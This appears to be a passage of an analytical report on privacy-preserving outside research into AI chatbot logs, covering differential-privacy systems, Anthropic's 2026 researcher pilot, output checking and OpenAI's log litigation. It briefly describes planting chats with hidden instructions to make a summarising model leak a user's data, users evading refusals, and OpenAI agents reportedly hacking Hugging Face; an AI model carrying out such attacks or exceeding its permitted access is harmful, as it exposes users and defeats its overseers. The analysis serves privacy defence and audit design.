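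They also say that Anthropic's report and audit did not consider this kind of attacker. This is partly unfair, because the appendix discusses both planted chats and malicious researchers. Researchers can't run the system themselves, and Anthropic reviews their questions and tries them on WildChat first. But the criticism of the audit is correct. Imperial's team received finished clusters, so it could not have tested the effect of planted chats, and its result can't show whether such an attack would work.

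Rough arithmetic suggests that sampling would make such an attack harder against Anthropic. If Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations from a billion, each would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of selection. An attacker would need to insert about 200,000 chats to get 50 into the sample, or about 800,000 to get 200. Even then, the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 4,000 chance of being in the sample. At the 2% success rate for 100,000 conversations, the overall chance of success would be about 1 in 200,000.

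This protection disappears when the developer searches the whole log for a rare harm, because the planted chats would almost certainly appear alongside the target's. Planting chats might be impractical in a study of how people use Claude at work but realistic in a study of conversations about suicide.

An experiment on the real system could settle most of the dispute. Anthropic could create test accounts with invented medical histories and let an outside team plant chats through ordinary accounts. The team would know the research question but not the exact sampling period, which is roughly what a dishonest researcher would know. Anthropic's normal abuse detection, minimum sizes and staff review would apply, and the reviewers should not know which study is the test.

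A random sample would rarely include the test targets, so Anthropic could put all of them in the sample and account for the odds of selection afterwards. If the attack failed on all 300 independent targets, the true success rate for targets in the sample would probably be below 1% (3 ÷ 300, a standard upper limit at 95% confidence). Anthropic should also report how many planted accounts its abuse detection caught, and repeat the experiment with a targeted search instead of a random sample.

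### Urania: descriptions written from noisy keyword counts

Another solution is to make sure that the model writing the description never sees anything that depends heavily on one conversation. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, present a system from Google Research that does this with differential privacy. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and the system converts the summary into numbers, much as Anthropic Insights does.
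2. A private version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, with enough noise that no single conversation can move them much. The system assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, but does not publish the assignments.
3. The system adds noise to each cluster's size and drops clusters that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
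5. Another model writes the description from those keywords alone.

The pharmacist's conversation might contribute "hospital", "medication", "error" and "report". The name of her ward is not on the list, so it can't reach the last model. Hidden instructions in a planted chat can't reach that model either, though at worst they can change which keywords the earlier model picks.

The guarantee also holds when an attacker controls all the other conversations, because differential privacy limits the effect of any one conversation regardless of what the others contain. The last model cannot weaken this limit, because it receives no private data other than the keywords.

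In the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the total epsilon was about 5, with 2 for clustering and 1 each for keyword counts, cluster sizes and building the keyword list. One conversation could still change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 148 (e⁵), so this is not a strong guarantee by itself.

Adding noise to protect privacy severely reduced the detail in Urania's results. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Anthropic's system on a public set of chats. Without noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics that the copy found. It covered 72% in the loosest private setting and only 8% in the strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Noise can also make an empty cluster look large enough to publish, and the system then picks keywords at random and describes conversations that never happened.

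When a model compared the two systems' descriptions of the same conversations, it chose Urania's 62 to 70% of the time, but both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 on a separate test. A researcher would probably learn little more than the general subject of a cluster from either description.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, and made it easier by including all the possible diseases in the keyword list. With an epsilon of 25, the attacker answered correctly 15 to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against the copy of Anthropic's system. With an epsilon of 50, the range was 58 to 100%. Both epsilon values are far too high for real use, so the experiment mainly shows that noise helps protect against the attack.

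### Google's use of Urania on real conversations

In November 2026 Google published a much larger study that used Urania, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). It covered 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people had created or edited images. The statistics had a combined epsilon of at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by no more than about 4%.

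Random sampling may explain why the epsilon is so low. If an analysis with epsilon ε includes each conversation with probability q, its epsilon for the full set falls to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), as long as nobody knows which conversations it included. With an epsilon of 5 and a 1 in 4,000 chance of selection, this comes to about 0.036. Google says it sampled conversations at random, but does not give the sampling rate in its account of the privacy budget.

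The results are more specific than Urania's early tests might suggest. They include about 800 clusters, with titles such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores" and "Visualizing Complex Organic Chemistry Structures and Reactions". A description can be this specific when many people do the same thing. Google also measured 21 features of the requests, such as whether users wanted to change the lighting or remove a person.

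The researchers still lost a good deal of detail. Noise prevented precise comparisons of the length and wording of prompts in different categories. The researchers treat their figures as directions and rough rankings, so the difference between Austria, where 28.3% of conversations specified the position of objects, and the United States, with 28.1%, is too small to rely on. Nobody could read the conversations to check the model's labels. If someone uploaded two photos and wrote "make this look like this", the system could not determine what the user wanted because it did not process the images.

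Some information was lost because of how the researchers selected clusters, not because of noise. For social uses, they kept only clusters that matched trends they already knew about from the press, social media and blogs. This suited a study of viral images, but an audit that did the same would miss new forms of abuse, because they would not match a known trend. The other categories covered marketing, education, products and architecture, so the study offers almost no evidence on harms such as fake sexual images of real people.

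The guarantee also applies to each conversation, not each person. Someone with 90 conversations in the data would have a worst-case epsilon of 3.6 (90 × 0.04), which allows a factor of about 37 instead of 1.04. Liu and colleagues list protecting all of a user's conversations as an unsolved problem. As with counts, including only one conversation per account would largely solve it.

### SHIP: an artificial table instead of descriptions

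Researchers who know their questions in advance may not need written descriptions. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real conversations.

SHIP starts from the researcher's questions. If she wants to know which symptoms users mention and which tests the chatbot suggests for them, a model turns this into two columns, symptom and test. The system then builds a tree of categories for each column, so "pain" might divide into "back pain" and "headache". One model proposes categories from the conversations, and the system keeps those whose noisy counts are high enough. Another model adds likely categories from general knowledge, in case the noise hid them. The system then counts how often the categories occur together, adds noise to those counts and generates a table of artificial rows that fit the noisy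 counts. The researcher can run as many further queries on this table as she likes without using more of the privacy budget.

Chen and colleagues compared SHIP with three other private methods by giving their outputs to a model and asking it factual questions about WildChat. With an epsilon of 1, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly using SHIP's table, 45% and 35% using two simpler kinds of table, and 6% using Urania's output.

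The test favoured SHIP. SHIP was told what kind of information the questions would need, while Urania's descriptions are meant for exploring data without specific questions. The reference answers also used three levels of categories, as SHIP does, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped it. SHIP's score fell to 53% with an epsilon of 5, although weaker privacy should make the answers more accurate, so differences of a few points probably mean little. But the gap between SHIP's 63% and Urania's 6% is too large to dismiss on these grounds, and it shows that Urania is a poor choice for a researcher who needs specific statistics.

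SHIP did badly on questions about how conversations moved from one topic to another, because it treated each complete sequence of topics as one category, and long sequences were too rare to detect over the noise. This is a serious gap for safety research, since users often get past a chatbot's safeguards over many turns. Chen and colleagues also did not test how well SHIP finds unexpected patterns, and finding such patterns is the main reason to use Anthropic Insights.

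A developer could use both approaches, publishing a noisy table for everyone and letting approved researchers read the more detailed descriptions inside a trusted research environment (TRE), where an access agreement forbids them to identify anyone. Output checkers would then have to review only the sentences researchers wanted to publish, instead of thousands of descriptions.

### Quotations and close paraphrases

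By default, no user's words should leave the environment. Someone who received the pharmacist's report might recognise a sentence quoted from it, and a search engine might find the same sentence elsewhere. Mehta's results support a ban on descriptions built from quoted messages, even when software removes names and numbers.

Anthropic quotes participants in its interview studies, which is more acceptable because it tells them beforehand how it plans to use their answers. According to its privacy page, Anthropic may also share their data with outside researchers or journalists, depending on what participants choose during the session. Ordinary chatbot users have made no such choice. A developer could ask a user for permission to quote a message, but the user couldn't consent on Dr Osei's behalf.

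When a finding depends on the exact wording of a conversation, the researcher can write a new prompt with invented details and test whether the chatbot fails in the same way. If it does, the new example contains no user's data, although a checker still has to consider whether it could be misused. If she can't reproduce the failure, a second approved reader can check her paraphrase against the original inside the environment.

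Software inside the environment could help enforce the rule by searching for any run of six or more words that a proposed sentence shares with a user's message. That would catch copied text but not a paraphrase. For paraphrases, the checker could apply a threshold to each detail instead of to the whole cluster. The checker could keep "medication error" if 60 of the 118 accounts in the pharmacist's cluster mentioned one, but would have to remove "children's cancer ward" if only one account mentioned it.

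The same check would probably have caught the basic CLIOPATRA leaks, because the disease's name appeared only in the target's chat. The check would need testing before anyone relied on it, since it relies on a model to identify which conversations support each detail, and an attacker might find a way around it.

### Models trained inside the environment

A researcher may also want to export a model she has trained on the conversations, such as a classifier that detects scams. A model is harder to check than a sentence, because nobody can read its weights and see what they contain. Attackers have extracted word-for-word training text from language models, and membership inference can work on models as well as tables. UK LLC's ban on exporting models is therefore the safest default.

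Some simple models store users' data directly. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new message by finding the most similar old ones, has to store the old messages or lists of numbers that represent them. A classifier that counts words stores its vocabulary, which may include a patient's surname. The lists of numbers used for clustering need the same protection as text, because software can sometimes reconstruct much of a message from them. By contrast, a formula with 20 coefficients fitted to 50,000 people's data is much closer to an ordinary statistical result. A checker could approve it after confirming that no coefficient depends on just a few people.

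A language model trained on users' chats should stay inside the secure environment, but the researcher can still publish its accuracy. If people outside need a working classifier, she can train a second one on public or invented chats, test it on real conversations inside the environment, and release it with its score. The second classifier will probably be less accurate, but it won't have been trained on users' chats.

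An exception might be reasonable if, for example, banks needed the more accurate scam detector. The developer would have to train it with differential privacy, limit the influence of each user rather than each conversation, and publish epsilon, the bound on that influence. Before release, the developer should also repeat the training with invented phone numbers and phrases added to the data, then have an outside team try to make that model reproduce them. The detector should stay inside the secure environment if the team succeeds. Even if the team fails, the checker still has to rely on epsilon, because a model can memorise text that the team didn't try to extract.

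## A complete run: Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Between February and August 2026, three outside groups designed studies of Claude conversations, and Anthropic ran the studies through Anthropic Insights. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had carried out public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The researchers wrote the questions and received descriptions and counts, but never worked inside the environment that held the conversations.

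### From proposal to published data

Anthropic chose all three groups. The Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford University wanted to study how people divide work with an AI system. The Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford was interested in how people feel while using Claude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, wanted to estimate how much time coding agents save. Anthropic says it chose groups that had expertise it lacked, and that it already knew and trusted to cope with the problems of a pilot. That is a sensible way to start, but it doesn't show how the company would treat unfamiliar researchers or persistent critics.

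METR also had a practical reason to want the data. It had been running experiments that compared developers' work with and without AI, but in February it reported that developers increasingly declined to work without AI, which biased the results (METR, 2026). Records of real use were one alternative to these experiments.

Anthropic wrote a primer on what its system could do and drafted an agreement with each group. The agreements let it review the research only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise the groups could publish whatever they found. Anthropic kept much broader rights when METR later assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact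 anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Each group then submitted a proposal and a configuration, meaning its full set of facets and settings. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped put the questions into a form the system could run. The team also assessed legal risk, but says it did not steer the questions towards flattering answers. The Stanford researchers wrote down themes independently, then grouped them and ended up with 17 facets, such as how serious a task was and who was leading the work.

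Trial runs on WildChat then let the groups compare the system's answers with the conversations themselves. The groups could revise their questions once more before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions by the same standards as the company's own research. Anthropic then ran each configuration on a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations and paid for the runs. Oxford and Stanford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code.

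Anthropic's staff read every cluster description for privacy, safety and quality before sharing anything. Stanford received 891 clusters with their sizes, along with tables showing how any two features were related. From these, Stanford could see that high-stakes conversations were longer. But two-way tables can't show whether high-stakes conversations were longer because more of them were about legal matters, since that involves three features. A researcher working directly on the records could check this with a line or two of code.

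The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a draft. Anthropic checked the drafts and asked for some corrections to how they described its system. In August it published the exact outputs the groups had received, a total of 2,077 rows according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Anyone can use them to repeat the groups' arithmetic, but not to check whether the model labelled a conversation correctly.

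| Stage | Ordinary trusted research environment (TRE) | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing researchers | Qualified researchers apply | Anthropic picked three groups it knew |
| Practice | Dummy records with the same columns | Real chats from another service |
| Analysis | The researcher works on the records or sends code | Anthropic runs the researcher's questions |
| Fixing a mistake | Change the code and run it again | Revise on WildChat before the main run |
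| Output checking | Staff check the results the researcher wants to take out | Staff check every description before the researcher sees it |
| Repeating the study | Another approved team can do it | Only Anthropic can do it |

The difference in output checking greatly affects the research. In an ordinary TRE, the researcher sees far more than she can publish, so she can investigate an odd figure before deciding whether to believe it, whereas the pilot's researchers saw only what Anthropic was willing to release.

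Anthropic found that the process was slow by an AI lab's standards and took a lot of staff time. It is now collecting expressions of interest from other researchers while it works out how many studies it can support.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic reports how many of the open-ended clusters it redacted or removed, and how many conversations they covered:

| Group | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
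|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic briefly told the groups why it had changed or removed each cluster. It says it shared the vast majority of results about misuse and withheld only those that described how users had got around its safeguards. A group could therefore learn that people had asked for help with a prohibited activity, but not which approach had worked. The published rates don't separate results withheld for this reason from those removed for privacy or poor quality. In Stanford's data, the affected clusters were on average more than twice the size of a typical cluster.

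Oxford's figures leave out one whole facet, which Anthropic removed because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions.

Stanford's *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* describes the removals differently. It says Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its policies, fewer than 5% of the total, before sharing the data. The two accounts probably refer to the same 4.28%, and Anthropic's is more likely to be right about the details because its staff made the removals. The difference matters to anyone studying misuse, because any rate of misuse calculated from the remaining data will be too low if Anthropic deleted the conversations themselves. If it deleted only descriptions, Stanford's totals still include the abusive conversations.

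### What the three groups found

Only Stanford has published a full paper. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic still described the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished, so the only results from those two groups are the early ones in Anthropic's announcement.

Stanford mainly studied how serious the work is that people bring to Claude. A model sorted tasks into four tiers based on whether the user could undo the outcome, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do. Of the conversations that contained a task, it put 20% in the lowest tier (such as personal notes), 24% in the next, 44% in a "consequential" tier that includes delicate client emails, and 12% in a high-stakes tier that includes regulatory filings. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average tier.

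These results are easy to misquote because each percentage has a different base. Anthropic's announcement states that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. The correct figure is about 37%, since 34% of conversations contained no task to classify. The table converts this and three other results from *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* to shares of the whole sample:

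| Finding | As published | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The task was consequential or high-stakes | 56% of conversations with a task | 37% |
| Claude taught the user something | 67% of conversations where the user wanted to learn | 47% |
| A hallucination caused friction | 8.3% of conversations with friction | 4% |
| The user's adversarial intent caused friction | 0.6% of conversations with friction | 0.3% |

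The model detected friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42% of those, the user and Claude together made it worse, typically because the user gave too little detail and Claude then misread the request. Users took active steps to fix the problem 78.7% of the time. Challenging Claude's reasoning was one of the most successful steps, with a productive outcome in 81.5% of cases.

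People led the work in 72% of conversations, with Claude assisting. In 18%, Claude did nearly all the work, and this was more common for slide decks (58.7%) than for personal medical guidance (4.9%).

Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, to be more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The relationships between states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of people browsing the internet.

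METR took Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI and compared them to how long the tasks took with different Claude models. Newer models seemed to save substantially more time. METR also tested the estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation.

A correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because estimates that are all three times too long can still correlate perfectly with the true times. A constant error matters less when comparing two models, because it cancels out. But the error won't cancel if people give the newer model different kinds of work, for which Claude's estimates are further off. In an earlier trial of a similar method, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff and estimated that they had finished tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster.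 METR treated those figures as a soft upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

### Which findings bear on safety

Some of the results are relevant to safety, although none of the groups set out to measure a specific harm. METR hopes to extend its method to measure how much AI speeds up researchers, which would show whether AI development is accelerating. Oxford's finding about warmth could be a starting point for studying emotional dependence, but it doesn't show whether Claude's warmth improves people's mood or whether cheerful people get warmer replies.

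Stanford's data suggest that people may supervise Claude less when the stakes are highest. As tasks moved from consequential to high-stakes, the share of conversations in which users adapted Claude's output fell from 60% to 52%, and the share in which they mainly tried to understand it rose from 11% to 21%. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* interprets this shift in its results section as users scrutinising the output closely before they rely on it, but warns in its conclusion that the shift might weaken human oversight where it matters most. Someone who asks Claude to explain a contract clause could be checking it or simply accepting it, and a researcher would have to read some of the conversations to tell which is more common.

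The hallucination figure probably leaves out the most dangerous cases. A false answer counts as friction only if it slows the user down, which usually requires someone to notice it. For example, if Claude gives a wrong drug dose and the user believes it and thanks Claude, the error isn't counted.

Stanford's definition of a task may also leave out such conversations. Stanford instructed the model to answer "not applicable" when a conversation has no clear stakes, and gave "pure Q&A with no deliverable" as an example. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants an answer, not a document, so the model could put that conversation among the 34% with no task. The definition suits a study of office work, but a safety researcher who reused the figures would need to know about it, particularly because personal health ranks near the bottom of Stanford's list of domains by seriousness.

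One cluster describes users who tried to get past Claude's refusals with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority. This is useful evidence of the general tactics people try, but outside researchers can't find out which ones worked because Anthropic withheld that kind of detail.

### How far to trust labels that nobody can check

All of these findings depend on a model's reading of conversations that no outsider has seen. Anthropic says its own employees don't see them either when they use the system for research. So when the descriptions produced by Oxford's question looked wrong, staff could suspect a problem with the question but couldn't confirm it by reading examples. A bad question that produced believable descriptions would probably have gone unnoticed.

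Stanford researchers tested each facet by labelling ten WildChat conversations by hand and comparing their labels with a model's. The labels initially matched only 56% of the time. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* reports that the researchers rewrote the questions until the model got all ten conversations right. This is a good way to find ambiguous wording, but it is very weak evidence of accuracy, because the questions were adjusted to fit those same ten conversations. Even on ten new conversations, a model that labels a facet correctly only 75% of the time would get a perfect score about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

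In their larger trial on WildChat, the researchers calculated the normalised entropy of the answers to measure how much they varied. It is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. Task criticality scored 0.75, so the question did separate conversations into groups. But a model that chose labels at random would score almost 1, so the test can't detect mistakes.

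WildChat's lean towards casual use also makes it a poor test of questions meant for Claude's traffic. Suppose a facet records whether the user accepted the output. In a WildChat conversation about a story, the user may well ask for another chapter or a different ending, which makes the answer clear. On Claude.ai, someone may copy a contract into a word processor and rewrite half of it there, and the transcript shows only that the conversation stopped. Such differences may explain why some questions that worked on WildChat failed on real Claude conversations. Anthropic's own researchers deal with such errors by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this because every new dataset would have needed another privacy review.

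Errors also arise when a question forces an answer, as when a model makes up an attitude to running because the question requires one. Stanford avoided this for its most sensitive questions by first asking whether there was any friction or any high-stakes task. It had no such first step for task decomposition, a scale that runs from asking for everything at once to breaking the work into small steps. All 249,834 conversations received a score, including those with no task to break down. The model gave 41% of them the lowest score, which the researchers took as a sign that people hand over whole jobs, though some of those users may just have been chatting.

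Descriptions of harm tend to be too severe, as the earlier examples from Anthropic's guidance showed. The model may first call a correct answer "overconfident" because it contains no caveats, and the model that names the cluster may then emphasise the worst answers in it. Anthropic also estimates that about 3% of conversations don't clearly fit their cluster's description. In a cluster of 10,000 conversations about spreadsheets, 300 that don't fit make no difference. They matter more when the description is an accusation, because a reader will assume it applies to everyone in the cluster.

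About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but the system puts each conversation in a single cluster. If someone spends forty messages on a tax return and then mentions that they no longer want to live, a facet about the user's task would probably put the conversation under tax. A researcher looking for such disclosures should ask a yes-or-no question about them instead of relying on topics.

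The accuracy figures from 2024 cover only what a conversation was about, so they don't settle any of this. Most of Oxford's study consists of facets that assess Claude's behaviour or the user's feelings, and nobody has published a similar test for those. Oxford's results have a further weakness if the same model read each whole conversation and rated both sides. A friendly exchange could then raise its scores for both Claude's warmth and the user's mood, and the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

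For these reasons, Anthropic warns that clusters "cannot be used to make strong claims about the prevalence of different harms". Most of Stanford's headline figures come from fixed categories, so the warning applies less to them. But the figures for sources of friction, including hallucinations and adversarial users, come from open-ended clusters. Two runs on the same data would produce different clusters, so these figures are best treated as rough.

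### Correcting the count of a rare harm

Fixed categories are still vulnerable to the false alarms described earlier. Suppose a harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations. A classifier finds 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless conversations, which would be a respectable result for most tasks. In a sample of 250,000, it would produce these numbers:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
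| Harmful | 250 | 225 |
| Harmless | 249,750 | 4,995 |
| Total | 250,000 | 5,220 |

A researcher who received only the total would report that 2.1% of conversations were harmful, about 21 times the true rate. Only 4.3% of the flagged conversations are harmful.

If she knows the classifier's error rates, she can correct the figure with a standard formula:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

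Here that gives (2.088% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But the formula works only if she knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If she thinks it is 1.9%, she gets 0.21%, more than double the true answer, and if she thinks it is 2.1%, she gets a negative number. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 300,000 harmless conversations, more than the whole sample.

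Reading a sample of the flagged conversations, as in the earlier example, takes much less work. A random 1,000 of the 5,220 should contain about 43 real cases, which implies roughly 225 among all the flagged conversations, with a margin of error of about 60 either way. Dividing 225 by the detection rate of 90% gives an estimate of 250 real cases, including those that were not flagged.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If the harm doubled to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 2.09% to 2.18%. A researcher could easily dismiss that as noise. A new Claude model with a slightly different writing style could also cause a change this small by triggering a few more false alarms.

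### Checks that an enclave would allow

The most useful addition to the pilot would be to have approved readers label a sample of real conversations, as suggested earlier, but without seeing the model's answers. Two people should label each conversation, because the model can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

The sample should contain 100 conversations for each of the five possible answers, because a random 500 from Stanford's data would include only about 40 that the model had labeled high-stakes. At five minutes per conversation, two readers would need about 83 hours in total, which is manageable for a study of this size.

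Suppose the readers agree with 80 of the 100 high-stakes labels and find five more high-stakes conversations among the 100 that the model called consequential. After weighting each category by its size, the estimated share of high-stakes conversations would barely change, from 7.9% of the sample to 7.8%. The published total would be sound, but a fifth of the conversations labeled high-stakes would be in the wrong category, so any description of what high-stakes users do would be based partly on other users' conversations.

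Blind labelling will rarely reveal how many cases of a rare harm the classifier missed. In the example above, the classifier missed 25 cases among about 245,000 unflagged conversations, and someone who read 1,000 of those conversations would most likely find none. The developer could instead add test conversations that contain the harm and count how many the classifier catches. Test conversations are probably easier to recognise than real ones, so this would overestimate the share of real cases the classifier catches.

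Some of the model's labels can be checked without anyone reading users' messages. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared the model's labels with records that the software creates automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. The same approach could test whether users labelled as frustrated are more likely to regenerate a reply or give it a thumbs-down. It can't test a label such as "warm", because no such record exists for it.

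For Oxford's question, one model could read only the user's messages and another only Claude's replies. If the link between warmth and good mood then disappeared, the labelling had probably created it. A link that remained would be more convincing, though a user's messages can still contain clues about how Claude behaved. The developer could also repeat the clustering several times and report only the patterns that appear in most runs.

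Blind labelling would change the pilot's main privacy promise, that nobody reads conversations for research. A developer could limit the labelling to conversations from users who have already agreed to human review. These users may differ from others, but they use the same product and models as the people in the study, so their conversations are a much better test than WildChat.

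## Who decides what is released when the data holder is under study

An AI developer that checks the results of an audit of its own chatbot has a stake in them, because releasing them may drive away customers or give evidence to someone who is suing it. The person who checks results in a health service seldom has such a stake. Mobile operators also control what leaves their servers, but a map of population movements rarely embarrasses the operator that supplied the data.

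A health body would have a stake too if a study examined deaths on its own waiting lists. And an AI developer has a legitimate reason to be strict about what is released, because users will blame it if a published result exposes them.

### How a checker's interest distorts the evidence

A checker with a stake in the result can skew what is released without falsifying anything. Checking involves many small decisions that can reasonably go either way, such as whether to allow a count of 6, whether a paraphrase is too close to the original, or whether a description of a jailbreak would help someone copy it.

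Suppose outside teams finish 20 studies of a chatbot, ten reassuring and ten alarming. The developer's staff approve nine of the reassuring studies and six of the alarming ones, and they can defend each refusal. Readers then see 15 studies, 60% of them reassuring, compared with half of the original 20. The published studies make the overall results look more favorable than they were, even though every published figure is correct.

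Developer staff who believe their product is safe will tend to suspect an error in an alarming result and ask for another round of checks, perhaps without noticing that they are treating it differently from a reassuring one. A delay can do as much damage as a refusal, since a finding that comes out eight months late may describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

### Privacy, misuse and trade secrets

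Developers have three good reasons to withhold a result, and different people are competent to judge each one.

| Reason | A result it might cover | Who could judge it | How a developer could stretch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A description that fits one pharmacist | A trained output checker from outside the company | By calling any small count a risk to users |
| Help to misusers | The wording that gets a chatbot to give a dangerous recipe | A security specialist, for example at a government AI institute | By hiding that the safeguard fails at all |
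| Trade secrets | The rules a company uses to detect scammers | A regulator, judge or arbitrator who hears both sides | By treating an embarrassing failure rate as confidential |

The privacy check is the easiest of these to hand over, because the checker needs the result, the counts behind it and a list of earlier releases, but doesn't need to know how the developer builds its models.

Judging whether a result would help misusers requires knowing how people attack chatbots, and the developer's staff often know the most about this. But the risk of misuse usually justifies only delaying a result, not withholding it permanently. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. An auditor could do the same with a jailbreak, and could publish the failure rate without the method in the meantime.

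Trade secret claims are the hardest to judge because only the developer knows what its competitors don't know, and it also gains the most from claiming secrecy. It should therefore have to name the specific information and explain how a competitor would use it. A developer could rarely justify withholding the share of conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm, because a competitor can't use that number to build anything.

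Developers often want to check results for accuracy too. This justifies letting them comment on a draft, since they will sometimes catch real mistakes, but it doesn't justify letting them block publication, because they can publish a reply.

### What OpenAI offers economists, and what it allowed METR

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited proposals for its Economic Research Exchange, a programme for outside researchers who study AI's effects on jobs, firms and households. Two months later, in the METR investigation mentioned earlier, it let three outsiders examine how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give some of the terms of that investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and Goyal and colleagues give others.

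| | Economic Research Exchange | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Researchers propose them, and OpenAI selects projects partly by fit with its own priorities | Seven, agreed in advance |
| Time | 2 to 12 months | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Payment from OpenAI | $25,000 per project, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant | None |
| Off limits | All conversation data | Queries to the main model involved, among other things |
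| Publication | Through an agreed OpenAI review path | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

The Exchange gives researchers approved product and usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. Its terms let them design and analyse a study independently. They must do the hands-on work themselves, so they do not have to trust a company analyst's figures. But they must also share intermediate findings with OpenAI, which coordinates publication "to ensure accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context".

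"Appropriate context" is much broader than privacy, misuse or trade secrets, because a company can say that almost any unwelcome finding lacks context. The request for proposals sets no deadline for the review and mentions no appeal. OpenAI calls the terms preliminary, so the signed agreements may be tighter. The agreements in Anthropic's pilot limited the company to four grounds for review.

These terms may do little harm to a study of wages or hiring. They would be a serious problem for a safety audit, but the Exchange isn't designed for one. Its suggested topics include health navigation and financial planning, but none covers how often ChatGPT harms someone, and nobody could measure that without conversation data anyway.

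METR's team had a narrower task and was free to be more critical. The right to redact seems to have mattered little here. Wijk and colleagues open by stating that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing "that was important to our conclusions". Such a statement is easy to write and lets readers see how much the redactions matter, so every audit under similar terms should include one. It can also reveal a problem, as when METR reported heavy redactions in its October assessment of Anthropic.

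The agreed scope probably limited the findings more than the redactions did. The team concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues explain that the scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The team therefore couldn't tell readers whether OpenAI had investigated itself properly or would prevent a repeat. Unlike a redacted paragraph, a question excluded from the scope leaves no visible gap in a report.

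METR doesn't take payment from companies for assessments of this kind, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs their permission to return. If an investigator writes a harsh report, the company may invite someone else next time, so it can put pressure on investigators without paying them or redacting anything.

### Twenty million conversations under a court order

Outsiders have also obtained ChatGPT logs against OpenAI's wishes. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on Times articles, and other publishers later brought similar cases. In May 2024 the publishers asked for chat logs related to their articles, which could show whether ChatGPT repeated their work. OpenAI replied that it couldn't easily search the logs because it compresses old conversations and would have to unpack billions of them to find every mention of the Times.

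The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* describes these as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business accounts and the API.

In October 2025, OpenAI and the publishers disagreed over who would search the sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to run search terms and hand over the matches, while the publishers wanted the whole sample. In November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all the conversations after removing identifying details.

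In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that nearly all of these conversations had nothing to do with the case. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001 to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations might be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI also argued that removing names doesn't make people anonymous, citing the woman whom Times reporters identified from AOL's search records. It also cited a 2021 case in which another judge of the same court ordered the use of search terms on a weight-loss app's chat logs, so that the plaintiffs would not read about unrelated users' anxieties. In an earlier letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) compared the demand to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

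A spokesperson for the Times told Fox News that "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", because OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats and a protective order would cover them. A protective order is a court's instruction on who may see evidence and what they may do with it. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), this order let the publishers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants read the chats but barred the Times from making them public outside the court process.

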